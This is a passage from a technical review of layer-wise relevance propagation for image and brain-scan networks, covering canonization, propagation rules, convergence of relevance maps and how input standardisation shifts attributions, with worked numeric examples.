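A ResNet adds each block's input to the block's output. In code, this addition is often written as a plus sign instead of a layer, so software that attaches rules to layers can't attach one to it. Pahde and colleagues used an additional Zennit canonizer that makes the addition an explicit layer.

Without this step, the software would use the ordinary gradient. A sum has slope 1 with respect to each of its terms, so both branches would receive the full relevance and the total would double at every block. Over the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the total could grow 65,536-fold if all other layers conserved relevance. Rescaling the map would hide this growth, but a branch that added 0.1 to the sum would still receive as much relevance as a shortcut that added 2.

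Once the addition is explicit, Zennit divides relevance in proportion to the signed terms. If the shortcut carries 3 and the block adds −1, a relevance of 2 is split into 3 for the shortcut and −1 for the block. As with LRP-0, terms that nearly cancel produce large shares of opposite sign, even in a preset that uses the z-plus rule for every convolution.

A negative block output also causes a problem for the z-plus rule. Suppose the −1 came from contributions of 1 and −2. The z-plus rule passes the relevance of −1 to the input that contributed 1, although that input raised the sum. LRP-0 would assign the two inputs relevances of 1 and −2. This problem follows from the algebra and can occur with both photographs and scans, so it does not by itself explain why a preset would work on one and fail on the other.

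### Tests with and without canonization

Pahde and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to measure the effect of canonization. They compared each network's maps before and after canonization, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. Two of the presets they tested, EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, are among the four later applied to brain scans.

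One measure was relevance mass accuracy, the fraction of total relevance that falls inside the region known to matter, here a box drawn around the object. Another was a perturbation test, which blurs regions in order of relevance and averages the fall in the class score. A larger fall suggests that the network used the regions marked as relevant.

| Network | Preset | Relevance mass accuracy, before → after | Fall in score, before → after |
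|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | EpsilonPlus | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | EpsilonPlus | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonPlus | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonPlus | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
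| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Canonization improved DenseNet-121's results on both measures. Before it, many of the network's maps concentrated relevance on small groups of pixels that, judging by the perturbation test, did not reflect what the network used. The ResNet-50 results are more ambiguous, because more relevance fell inside the box after canonization, but blurring the most relevant regions lowered the score no more than before.

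EfficientNet-B0 with EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 did worse on both measures after canonization. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the preset itself suits this network poorly. With Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the z-plus rule, EfficientNet-B0's relevance mass accuracy also fell, from 0.79 to 0.72, although its perturbation score rose slightly.

With both presets, canonization also made the LRP maps for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 more sensitive to small changes in the image. DenseNet-121 was the exception, and with EpsilonPlus its average sensitivity fell from 0.63 to 0.19. A further test, which compared each map with the map for another randomly chosen class, gave mixed results. Where the maps became more alike, Pahde and colleagues suggest that both had become more focused on the same object. Another possible reading is that the maps depended less on the class they were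 meant to explain.

Objects in ImageNet tend to lie near the centre, so a method can score well by highlighting the middle of every picture. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on Pascal VOC, whose scenes are more varied, using exact object outlines. The pattern was similar. Relevance mass accuracy on ResNet-50 rose from 0.35 to 0.39 with EpsilonPlus and from 0.38 to 0.41 with EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, while the perturbation scores hardly changed. EfficientNet-B0 with EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 again got worse on both measures.

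CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, has stronger ground truth because its masks mark the objects needed to answer each question. Pahde and colleagues used it to test a Relation Network with the box rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule elsewhere. Canonization raised relevance mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.83 on simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 on complex ones. With Excitation Backprop, canonization lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70 on simple questions and from 0.82 to 0.77 on complex ones. The benefit of canonization therefore depends on the rules applied afterwards. In a separate search on VGG-13, canonization also changed which gamma values worked best in the early layers.

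### Alternatives to folding

Some researchers keep batch normalization as a separate layer with its own rule, the simplest of which passes relevance through unchanged. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared this rule with folding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, folding gave a clearer contrast between object and background, especially when the two had similar colours. On handwritten digits, the two treatments differed little for a convolutional network. For fully connected networks, both produced unusable maps that highlighted the whole centre of the image, possibly because the digits always appear there.

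Guillemot and colleagues judged these maps by eye and expected a good one to mark the outlines and important shapes that a person would pick out. Their results show that folding makes maps look more like what they expected, which is weaker evidence than the perturbation tests. The uncanonized maps in the two comparisons also differed, because Guillemot and colleagues passed relevance through the normalization unchanged, whereas Pahde and colleagues used Zennit, which falls back on the gradient. The uncanonized maps from Pahde and colleagues therefore probably correspond to the second row of the first table above.

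Guillemot and colleagues also describe earlier work that tried several existing rules on the normalization layers of MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet and proposed a new one for them. A dedicated rule can be useful where folding is awkward, as in a DenseNet. But such a rule receives only the weighted sum, not the individual contributions to it. In the worked example, the sum is 2 whether the contributions are 3 and −1 or 2 and 0. A z-plus step below the normalization will always favour the inputs that raised the sum, even when a negative scale means they lowered the output.

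A newer approach applies rules to the elementary operations into which a deep-learning library breaks a network, such as additions and matrix multiplications. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a program with rules for 47 types of operation. It covered nearly all of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including every one in ResNet-50, without changes for individual models. The main obstacle was that libraries discard the inputs of an addition after the forward pass, since they aren't needed to compute the gradient. DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance between these inputs, continues down the network until it finds a stored value, and recomputes the missing inputs from it.

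DynamicLRP removes the need to write a new canonizer for each architecture's skip connections, but it does not make LRP implementation invariant. Two networks that reach the same output through different operations can still receive different relevance scores. The user also still has to choose a rule for dividing relevance at an addition. DynamicLRP divides it in proportion to the absolute size of each input. If a shortcut carries 3 and a block adds −1, a relevance of 2 is split into 1.5 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the block, where Zennit would give 3 and −1. Using absolute sizes avoids cancellation but assigns positive relevance to a block that reduced the output.

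On VGG-16, Lee and colleagues compared how quickly the network's score fell when they blurred the most relevant pixels first and when they blurred the least relevant first. The gap between the two score curves was 1.77 for DynamicLRP, 1.69 for Zennit's LRP and 1.50 for SmoothGrad, where higher is better. The standard VGG-16 has no batch normalization, so this comparison provides little evidence about how best to handle it.

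### Normalization in 3D medical networks

Batch normalization folds in 3D networks exactly as it does in 2D ones, since its statistics are fixed after training. The network must be in evaluation mode, because in training mode the layer calculates its statistics from the current batch instead of using the stored values.

Many 3D networks use instance or group normalization instead of batch normalization, partly because scans are so large that only a few fit in each batch. Instance normalization computes a mean and standard deviation for each channel of each scan, and group normalization does so for groups of channels. These statistics change with every scan, so they can't be merged into a fixed set of weights.

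One workaround is to calculate the statistics for a given scan, treat them as constants and fold them into weights for that scan alone. This reproduces the output exactly but ignores how the voxels affect it through the mean and standard deviation. In an extreme case, a channel has only two values, 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which normalize to −1 and 1. If the first value rises to 1.5, the two values still normalize to −1 and 1. With the statistics held constant, the first output would appear to rise by 0.5.

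In a real scan, a single voxel barely affects the channel mean, but the voxels together have a large effect. Multiplying a whole channel by a positive constant leaves its instance-normalized values unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilizing constant. Input times gradient, calculated for the values entering the normalization, must therefore sum to zero over the channel, whatever the network predicts. Relevance from LRP-0 with frozen statistics does not have to sum to zero, so the two methods can give different maps here, although they are identical in an ordinary ReLU network.

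Researchers have done less work on normalization layers that compute their statistics from each input, such as instance and group normalization. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, extended LRP to an older kind of layer whose normalization also depends on the input, and tested it on three sets of photographs. For normalizations whose parameters vary, Guillemot and colleagues proposed writing the convolution as a fully connected layer, but they did not test this. For a single channel of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, the matrix would have about 780 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. DynamicLRP's list of supported operations includes layer normalization, which also computes its statistics from each input, but not instance or group normalization.

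A missing canonization step cannot explain the presets' poor performance on the brain-scan benchmark, because Siegel and colleagues canonized both their 3D ResNet-50 and their second architecture, a DenseNet.

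## What is lost when negative contributions are dropped

If canonization is not the cause, the propagation rules may be. The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives them half the weight of positive ones. As one possible mechanism, Siegel and colleagues suggest that this may help to locate an object in a photograph but "lead to flawed attributions in regression tasks". They did not test this idea and moved their analysis of how sensitive LRP is to its settings to a separate manuscript.

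Simple examples confirm that these rules can distort a map. It is less clear that regression is what makes the distortion harmful.

### A unit that measures a difference

Suppose a ReLU unit subtracts input x₂ from input x₁. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 4, the output is 1. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the unit is equally sensitive to both inputs. If the unit's relevance equals its output, the rules divide that relevance as follows.

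| Rule | x₁ = 5 | x₂ = 4 | Size of x₂'s share relative to x₁'s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −4 | 80% |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 67% |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 50% |
| Z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows how bright x₂ would look beside x₁ in a map that ignores signs. For the alpha-beta and z-plus rules, this percentage would not change if x₂ were 1 or 4.9.

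However, LRP-0 is not necessarily the right standard. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the change in output from adding an input over every order in which the inputs can be added. If zero stands for an absent input, x₁ raises the output by 5 when added first and by 1 when added after x₂, for an average of 3. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, because the ReLU holds the output at zero, and adding it after x₁ lowers the output by 4, for an average of −2. The gamma rule with γ = 0.2 gives exactly these values. Compared with them, LRP-0 overstates the size of both contributions by as much as the z-plus rule understates it.

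The match is not entirely a coincidence of the numbers. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) notes that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, bring LRP closer to the Shapley value in practice. Damping negative contributions somewhat may therefore improve a map, even though removing them completely hides an input that the output depends on.

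### Evidence against a class and comparison with the rest of the brain

The harm depends on where the negative contributions come from. Suppose a classifier computes a "dog" score for a photograph of a dog beside a cat. Features of the cat may lower that score. A rule that drops these negative contributions removes relevance from outside the dog's outline, so the map does better on a localisation test but omits part of the reason for the score.

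Some prediction targets require a network to judge a regional brain volume against the rest of the brain. Siegel and colleagues deliberately created such targets by predicting each regional measure from patterns shared by many other brain measures and keeping only the remainder. The corrected volume of the hippocampus is therefore roughly how much larger or smaller it is than the rest of that brain would suggest. To estimate it, a network needs information from both the hippocampus and the other regions, so the other regions act as suppressor variables. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that medical users need maps that give priority to the target region.

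A network can represent such a signed difference with two ReLU units. The first computes the region minus the rest, the second computes the reverse, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Only one unit is active at a time.

| Rule | Region 5, rest 4: relevance of region and rest | Region 4, rest 5: relevance of region and rest |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 and −4 | 4 and −5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and −2 |
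| Z-plus rule | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |

The z-plus rule gives the region all the relevance when it is larger than expected, which is more than a perfect localisation score would require. When the region is smaller than expected, the rule puts all the relevance on the rest of the brain.

The difference in size between the regions makes this asymmetry worse. Suppose the target region has 4,000 voxels and the rest of the brain has a million. In the second case, LRP-0 gives each voxel in the region 0.001 and each voxel elsewhere −0.000005, so the region is 200 times as bright and the comparison with the rest is practically invisible. This may be why input times gradient located the targets well even though the task required information from elsewhere. The z-plus rule leaves the region blank, and rescaling the map then brightens the faint relevance outside it, which would look like a widespread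 artefact.

If the networks in the benchmark work this way, the presets should produce more false highlights for people whose region is smaller than expected than for people whose region is larger. Siegel and colleagues averaged their scores over all test subjects, so separating the scores by the sign of the target would be an easy first test of the hypothesis. A negative result would not rule it out completely, because a network can represent the same difference in other ways. For example, a single unit with a large positive bias could stay active for everyone, and the z-plus rule would then always favour the region.

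### Why the last layer only rescales the map

With all four presets, a negative regression output cannot by itself change where a map is bright after the benchmark's processing. The presets use the epsilon rule in the last layer, which has a single output in these networks, so the rule multiplies the contribution aₖwₖ of every feature k by the same factor. In all the layers below, outgoing relevance scales in proportion to incoming relevance, so this factor multiplies the whole map.

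For example, suppose three features contribute 0.8, −1.5 and 0.2 to an output of −0.5, and ε is negligible. If propagation starts from the output, their relevances are 0.8, −1.5 and 0.2. If it starts from 1, each relevance is multiplied by −2, giving −1.6, 3 and −0.4.

Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of each voxel's relevance, smoothed the map and divided it by its 99th percentile. These steps remove any factor common to all voxels, whether positive or negative. The relevance entering the convolutions is therefore proportional to the features' true contributions, and any distortion must arise closer to the input.

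Their comparison of patients with multiple sclerosis and healthy people was an exception because they kept only positive relevance, which a reversed sign would swap with negative relevance. But they found comparable patterns when they repeated the analysis with absolute values, so a reversed sign probably does not explain the contradiction between the methods.

### The choice of reference value

A relevance map explains an output relative to a reference value. In classification, the natural reference is the decision boundary, where the score is zero. Regression has no such boundary, but Letzgus and colleagues point out that LRP and many other methods still assume a reference of zero, sometimes implicitly. They recommend choosing a reference value that suits the user's question, because coarse and uninteresting effects may otherwise dominate the explanation. They also discourage applying methods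 developed for classification to regression unchanged.

Asking why a network estimated an age of 70 rather than 60 is different from asking why it estimated 70 rather than 0. Suppose the estimate is x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ = 50 is a general property of adult brains and x₂ = 10 measures the ventricles. Relative to zero, the contributions are 50 and 20 years. A similar brain with x₁ = 48 and x₂ = 6 would give an estimate of 60. Relative to that brain, the contributions are 2 and 8 years, so the ventricles now contribute more than the general property. Both explanations are correct. Both are also in years, the unit of the prediction, and Letzgus and colleagues consider this an advantage for users.

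More than one brain would give an estimate of 60, and the attribution depends on which one is used for comparison. Relative to a brain with x₁ = 40 and x₂ = 10, for example, x₁ would account for all ten years. Letzgus and colleagues mention choosing a reference input close to the one being explained. Here, the closest brain with an estimate of 60 has x₁ = 48 and x₂ = 6.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a network that Mamalakis and colleagues trained to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. The explanation of a 15.4°C estimate highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics when the reference was zero. The explanation for 2022 highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans when the reference was the 1850–1880 average. The attributions were small when the reference was 2025, a slightly warmer year. These explanations came from methods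 that let the user choose a reference input, which standard LRP does not.

Subtracting 60 from the network's output does not solve this problem, because it changes only the last layer's bias. The features' contributions aₖwₖ stay the same, so by the argument above the map changes at most by a constant factor. Standardising the targets does not solve it either. Converting a trained network's output from standard deviations back into years adds the average age to the bias and rescales the map without changing its pattern.

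In LRP, the rule chosen for each neuron determines its reference, as in the deep Taylor derivation. For the difference unit with inputs of 5 and 4, the reference is (0, 0) under LRP-0 and (4, 4) under the z-plus rule. Relative to (4, 4), x₁ accounts for the whole output. Relative to (5, 5), x₂ would account for all of it, with a positive sign, because it lies below its reference value. The z-plus answer is defensible for one unit, but in a whole network each neuron has its own reference, and there may be no scan that matches all of them.

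### A test on a system with known equations

The strongest direct evidence on rule choice in regression comes from *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, which used a much simpler setting. This was the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from a 1963 model of convection whose solutions are chaotic. A network with three hidden layers of ReLUs learned to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead from their current values, and it explained 99.99 per cent of the variance on test data.

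Because the equations are exact, the researchers could calculate without the network how strongly each future variable depends on each present one. They multiplied these slopes by the present values to get a physical counterpart of input times gradient, and built other counterparts for methods with different definitions. They compared all the explanations at 500 points.

They tested the z-plus rule in the second-to-last layer and used the epsilon rule everywhere else. With signs included, input times gradient correlated at 0.95 with both the epsilon and gamma rules but at only 0.68 with the z-plus version. With absolute values, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50, so taking absolute values, as Siegel and colleagues did with their maps, did not remove the difference. The z-plus version gave too much weight to some parts of the system's path and too little to others, which the researchers attribute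 to its favouring inputs that push the prediction up.

These results show that dropping negative contributions substantially changes an explanation in regression, even in one layer of a small network, but not that the z-plus version is wrong. The physical counterpart has the same formula as input times gradient, so it favours LRP-0 by construction, and the researchers treat it as a ground truth only for methods that share its definition. The experiment also has only three inputs, so nothing in it resembles a small region inside a large image. It included no classification task, so it cannot show that dropping negative contributions does more harm in regression than in classification.

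The same researchers accept the z-plus rule for some regression tasks. They consider it a natural choice in a study by Hilburn and colleagues, whose network estimated the strength of radar echoes from satellite and lightning data. The output could not be negative, and Hilburn and colleagues were interested in high values. The researchers also describe a study of Arctic sea ice by Hoffman and colleagues that used z-plus in the convolutional layers and epsilon elsewhere, much like the EpsilonPlus preset. The resulting maps agreed with known influences such as wind, but this is weak evidence that they are faithful.

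### Why z-plus maps can lose track of the output

Stacking many z-plus layers causes a further problem. At each layer, the rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix of non-negative shares. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that the product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1. Every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same column, so whatever relevance enters at the top, the same pattern comes out at the bottom, and only its overall size and sign can change.

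In a small example of the effect, each layer has two neurons, A and B. The lower A receives 70 per cent of the upper A's relevance and 40 per cent of the upper B's, and the lower B receives the rest.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A: A, B | All relevance starts at B: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

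After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started, even if some of the relevance from the last layer is negative. If A starts with 1.4 and B with −0.9, the result after five layers is about 0.29 and 0.21, which is nearly the same pattern at half the size. The opposing evidence has cancelled out and doesn't appear in a separate place.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit as the number of layers grows and excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutions with one-pixel filters, different positions never mix, so convergence happens only within each position. Larger filters overlap and mix positions gradually. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50, where the last group of convolutions has a grid of only 7 × 7 positions.

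A converged map still varies between images, because the shares depend on the activations, but it loses the influence of the later layers, which combine the detected features into a prediction. In a network that estimates hippocampal volume, the early layers may respond to many edges and structures, while the later ones select the few that matter. A converged map would still show the edges, without indicating which of them affected the estimate.

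Sixt and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 200 images for each. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. They also replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map changed. In a third test, they inserted random relevance values at a chosen layer, passed them down and measured how closely the results from different starting values pointed in the same direction.

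Many methods were insensitive to the later layers. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were almost identical. Randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of a z-plus map. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it allows negative shares and the theorem does not cover it. Even α = 5 gave considerable convergence on ResNet-50. Larger values prevented convergence but produced noisy maps. LRP-0 does not converge, because it is equivalent to input times gradient.

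DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was the only modified form of backpropagation in the study that passed. Its positive and negative relevance can influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their conclusion that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence. This experiment is more informative than a comparison between unrelated methods because only one feature changed.

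### The dispute over randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight-randomization test in 2018 as a sanity check. Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's originators, criticised it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They showed that uninformative maps can easily score well on it, since a noisy map changes a great deal whenever anything changes. They also found that it ranks methods differently from tests that measure how well a map reflects the network's output.

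They also argue that even a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers are randomized, because the activations below those layers stay the same. If one channel has an activation of 10 and another has 0.1, random weights of similar size will usually make the first contribute far more, as it may have before randomization.

This is a good reason not to rank methods by the randomization test alone, but convergence is still a problem. It follows from the algebra, and Sixt and colleagues also measured it by inserting random relevance into an unchanged network. Strong shared activations can explain why maps for two classes look alike, but they do not easily explain why maps for a cat and a dog in different parts of a picture are almost identical.

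### Stability and its price

Dropping negative contributions does have a numerical benefit. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) shows that if the relevance at the output is non-negative and adds up to 1, every relevance value under the z-plus rule lies between 0 and 1, however large the network's weights are. The corresponding limit for gradients grows with the size of the weights in every layer.

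For the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, the limit on the range of values over n layers is 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹. This limit also does not depend on the weights, but with β = 1 and 50 layers it is about 10³⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice. The gamma rule has a limit only if γ is large enough relative to the balance of negative and positive contributions. With γ = 100, for example, the negative contributions to a neuron must total less than ten times the positive ones. At that setting, the rule is nearly the same as z-plus, and the difference unit with inputs of 5 and 4 has relevances of 1.008 and −0.008.

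When a user averages maps over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, the number of copies needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the square of the range of the map's values. If the values lie between 0 and 1, about 185 copies are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of its long-run value with 95 per cent probability. If the range is 10, the same guarantee requires about 18,000 copies.

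Binder and colleagues checked the practical effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They averaged maps over two separate sets of noisy copies and measured the distance between the averages. On ResNet-50 with 25 copies per set, the typical distance for input times gradient was 337 times that for z-plus and 52 times that for α = 2 and β = 1. Most of the difference came from the scale of the maps. When they rescaled all averages to the same overall size, the ratios fell to 5.4 and 2.4. When they changed colour and brightness instead of adding noise, the ratios were 2.7 and 1.2. On a transformer, the gamma rule was less stable than input times gradient after rescaling.

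Convergence to rank 1 explains more directly than the limits why LRP maps change little when the weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues attribute this to the limits, but those restrict only the size of relevance, and two maps within the same limit can have completely different patterns. Convergence also means that stability and insensitivity may have the same cause. For the difference unit, z-plus gives x₂ a share of zero in every noisy copy in which the unit is active, so averaging makes the map smoother without showing that x₂ matters.

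### Why photographs may hide the problem

Convergence affects classifiers as well as regression networks, so it cannot by itself explain why the presets did well on photographs and poorly on scans. The difference may come from the tests. ImageNet photographs often have one prominent object, and Siegel and colleagues scored each map by how much of its strongest positive relevance fell on the object named by the label. A map that highlights whatever is most conspicuous can score well this way even if it hardly depends on the class. In a brain scan, the most conspicuous structures include the ventricles and the brain stem, while the target may be a small region with faint boundaries, in which case such a map would score poorly.

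This explanation and the regression hypothesis lead to different predictions. If regression is the cause, the presets should work better when a network classifies scans and fail when a network estimates a quantity from photographs. If conspicuousness is the cause, they should fail on inconspicuous targets in both kinds of task. The brain-scan benchmark includes two classification tasks, in which networks had to recognise artificial diseases that combine a large measure in one region with a small measure in another. It used photographs only for classification, so it did not test the presets on regression from photographs. A network like the one Letzgus and colleagues used to estimate age from pictures of faces could be used for that test.

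## How standardised intensities change the map

Siegel and colleagues also suspect that extreme z-scored intensities amplify relevance in high-contrast structures such as the ventricles and the brain stem. LRP-0 and several other rules multiply by the voxel's value, so, like input times gradient, they give no relevance to a voxel at zero. Preprocessing determines which intensity becomes zero, and this choice changes the map even when every prediction stays the same.

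### One neuron on two scales

Siegel and colleagues report a mean of 232.55 and a standard deviation of 414.41 for T1-weighted scans, a common type of structural scan on which fluid looks dark. Standardising with these values changes an empty background voxel to about −0.56, a voxel at the mean to 0, and a voxel with a raw intensity of 1,476 to about 3. A first-layer neuron with no bias and a weight of 0.2 on each of these three voxels would output 0.488.

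Folding the standardisation into the neuron's weights and bias, much as canonization folds in batch normalization, lets the neuron take raw intensities. Each weight becomes 0.2/414.41, or about 0.00048, and the bias becomes −0.337. Both versions give the same output for any scan, which here is still 0.488. If the neuron's relevance equals its output and the bias counts as a negative contribution, the three voxels receive the following relevances.

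| Rule | Standardised inputs: background, mean voxel, bright voxel | Raw inputs: background, mean voxel, bright voxel |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −0.112, 0, 0.600 | 0, 0.112, 0.712 |
| Z-plus rule | 0, 0, 0.488 | 0, 0.066, 0.421 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −0.488, 0, 0.976 | 0, 0.133, 0.843 |
| Flat rule | 0.163, 0.163, 0.163 | 0.163, 0.163, 0.163 |

Under LRP-0, every voxel receives 0.112 more relevance on the raw scale, and the bias receives −0.337, which offsets the increase. Under the alpha-beta rule, the background's relevance changes most. On the standardised scale, the background is the only input with a negative contribution, so it receives the whole negative share. On the raw scale, that share goes to the bias.

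With LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network, the map for raw inputs equals the map for standardised inputs plus 0.56 times the gradient. Subtracting the mean causes all of this difference. Dividing all voxels by the same number does not change the map, because a matching change in the weights cancels it exactly.

The difference also arises entirely in the first layer. The activations above it are identical in the two versions, so the same relevance arrives at each first-layer neuron, and only the final division among the voxels differs. (At the borders of the volume, the versions match only with suitable padding. A zero added around a standardised scan stands for an intensity of 232.55, so the raw scan needs padding with that value.)

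### The argument from shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used the same construction in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* to argue that many attribution methods are unreliable. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. Both versions were 98.3 per cent accurate and gave the same output and gradient for every digit.

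The gradient maps were therefore identical, but the maps from input times gradient and from LRP changed. Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP here as deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero, which corresponds to LRP-0. They propose a requirement called input invariance, which says that transforming the input in a way that does not affect the model should not change the map.

They also tested integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight path from a reference image to the input and multiplies them by the difference between the two. The maps changed when the reference was all zeros but not when it was black, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because adding a constant to the images shifted that value too. When the researchers instead added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the maps even with the black reference, although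 it had no effect on the adjusted network's output. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, passed both tests. SmoothGrad averages the maps of another method, and it passed or failed as that method did.

For input times gradient, a suitable shift can produce almost any map. If a pixel has value x and slope g, adding m to the pixel changes its relevance from gx to g(x + m). Choosing m = s/g − x gives the pixel any desired relevance s, as long as g is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues constructed such a shift from a hand-drawn cat.

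The two maps can both be correct because they describe contributions relative to different references. In the example above, a voxel of intensity 232.55 contributes nothing relative to another voxel of that intensity, but 0.112 relative to an empty one. This explanation helps readers of a brain map only if the researchers state the reference, because few would guess that zero means an intensity of 232.55.

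Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. If everyone subtracts the training mean, a constant added to all intensities cancels out before it reaches the network. The maps then agree, but this does not make the mean a sensible reference or guarantee invariance to other transformations.

### What a zero image looks like

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that normalising the inputs makes the mean state the implicit reference for input times gradient. A variable near its mean then receives little attribution, which the paper considers right, though it warns that the mean may not be a state that can occur. In its Lorenz-63 experiment, the zero state of the unnormalised inputs was no better as a reference, because the system never visits it.

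In that experiment, each of the three variables had its own mean. The brain scans have a single mean for all voxels, so an all-zero input is a uniform grey block that fills the whole volume, including the space outside the head, rather than an average brain.

The block is also darker than most brain tissue. The calculation probably included the background, because the mean is low and the standard deviation is large. If the brain fills about a quarter of the volume, its average intensity is about 930, which becomes 1.68 after standardisation. Zero therefore lies between the background and typical tissue, probably close to the intensity of fluid or of voxels at the edge of the brain.

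Siegel and colleagues object to input times gradient because zero-intensity voxels represent non-brain tissue or acquisition artefacts, which they do not consider a meaningful comparison. That description of zero fits raw intensities better than the standardised ones their networks received. But the grey block is hardly a more meaningful reference, so their objection is still reasonable.

An average brain can be used as the reference instead. Input times gradient then multiplies each slope by the voxel's difference from the average at that position. Suppose a voxel has an intensity of 1,000 where the average is 1,050. Its relevance is 1.85 times the slope relative to the grey block, but −0.12 times the slope relative to the average brain, so both the size and the sign change. The second value is suited to showing what is unusual about this person's scan.

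The average scan also has weaknesses as a reference. The folds of the cortex differ between people and do not line up after the linear registration used in the benchmark, so the average is blurred there. A large difference from it may mean only that a fold lies a few millimetres from its usual place. Siegel and colleagues used the mean of 10,000 training scans as the reference for DeepLIFT, but call mean-intensity references ad hoc. They would prefer a large set of representative scans but consider this computationally infeasible.

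In practice, the choice may matter less than the algebra suggests. In *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages*, Taylor, Shock and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate age from T1-weighted scans and applied DeepLIFT with two references: an image of zeros, which they describe as the scan's background, and a composite of all the test scans. They counted how much of each brain region fell within the top 1 per cent of relevance, and the two references gave almost identical results. The comparison is coarse, since it averages over people and ignores where relevance lies within a region. They also tested DeepLIFT, not LRP, so LRP maps may not be equally stable.

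SmoothGrad without the multiplication needs no reference image, which is one reason Siegel and colleagues prefer it, but it still depends partly on the intensity scale. If the standard deviation of the noise is set to 10 per cent of the image's range, it is 0.36 for a scan that runs from −0.56 to 3. A single voxel with a value of 10 would raise it to 1.06 for the whole scan.

### Photographs are standardised too

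Networks trained on ImageNet usually receive standardised photographs, which can contain negative values just as standardised scans can. Negative inputs therefore don't explain why LRP would work on photographs but fail on scans. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* subtracts means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue channels and divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Siegel and colleagues used the same constants for their photographs. These constants turn pure black into −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80, and pure white into 2.25, 2.43 and 2.64.

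After standardisation, black pixels in these photographs are further from zero than the background of a scan. Input times gradient gives no relevance to one colour, a muted grey-brown. The presets did well on these photographs, so neither standardisation nor negative values can explain their failure on scans.

The differences in how the values are distributed matter more. No pixel in a photograph can exceed 2.64 after standardisation, whereas a scan has no fixed maximum. With the constants above, an unusually bright voxel with a raw intensity of 4,377 would have a standardised value of 10. Such values could come from a blood vessel or from fat that the software failed to remove with the skull.

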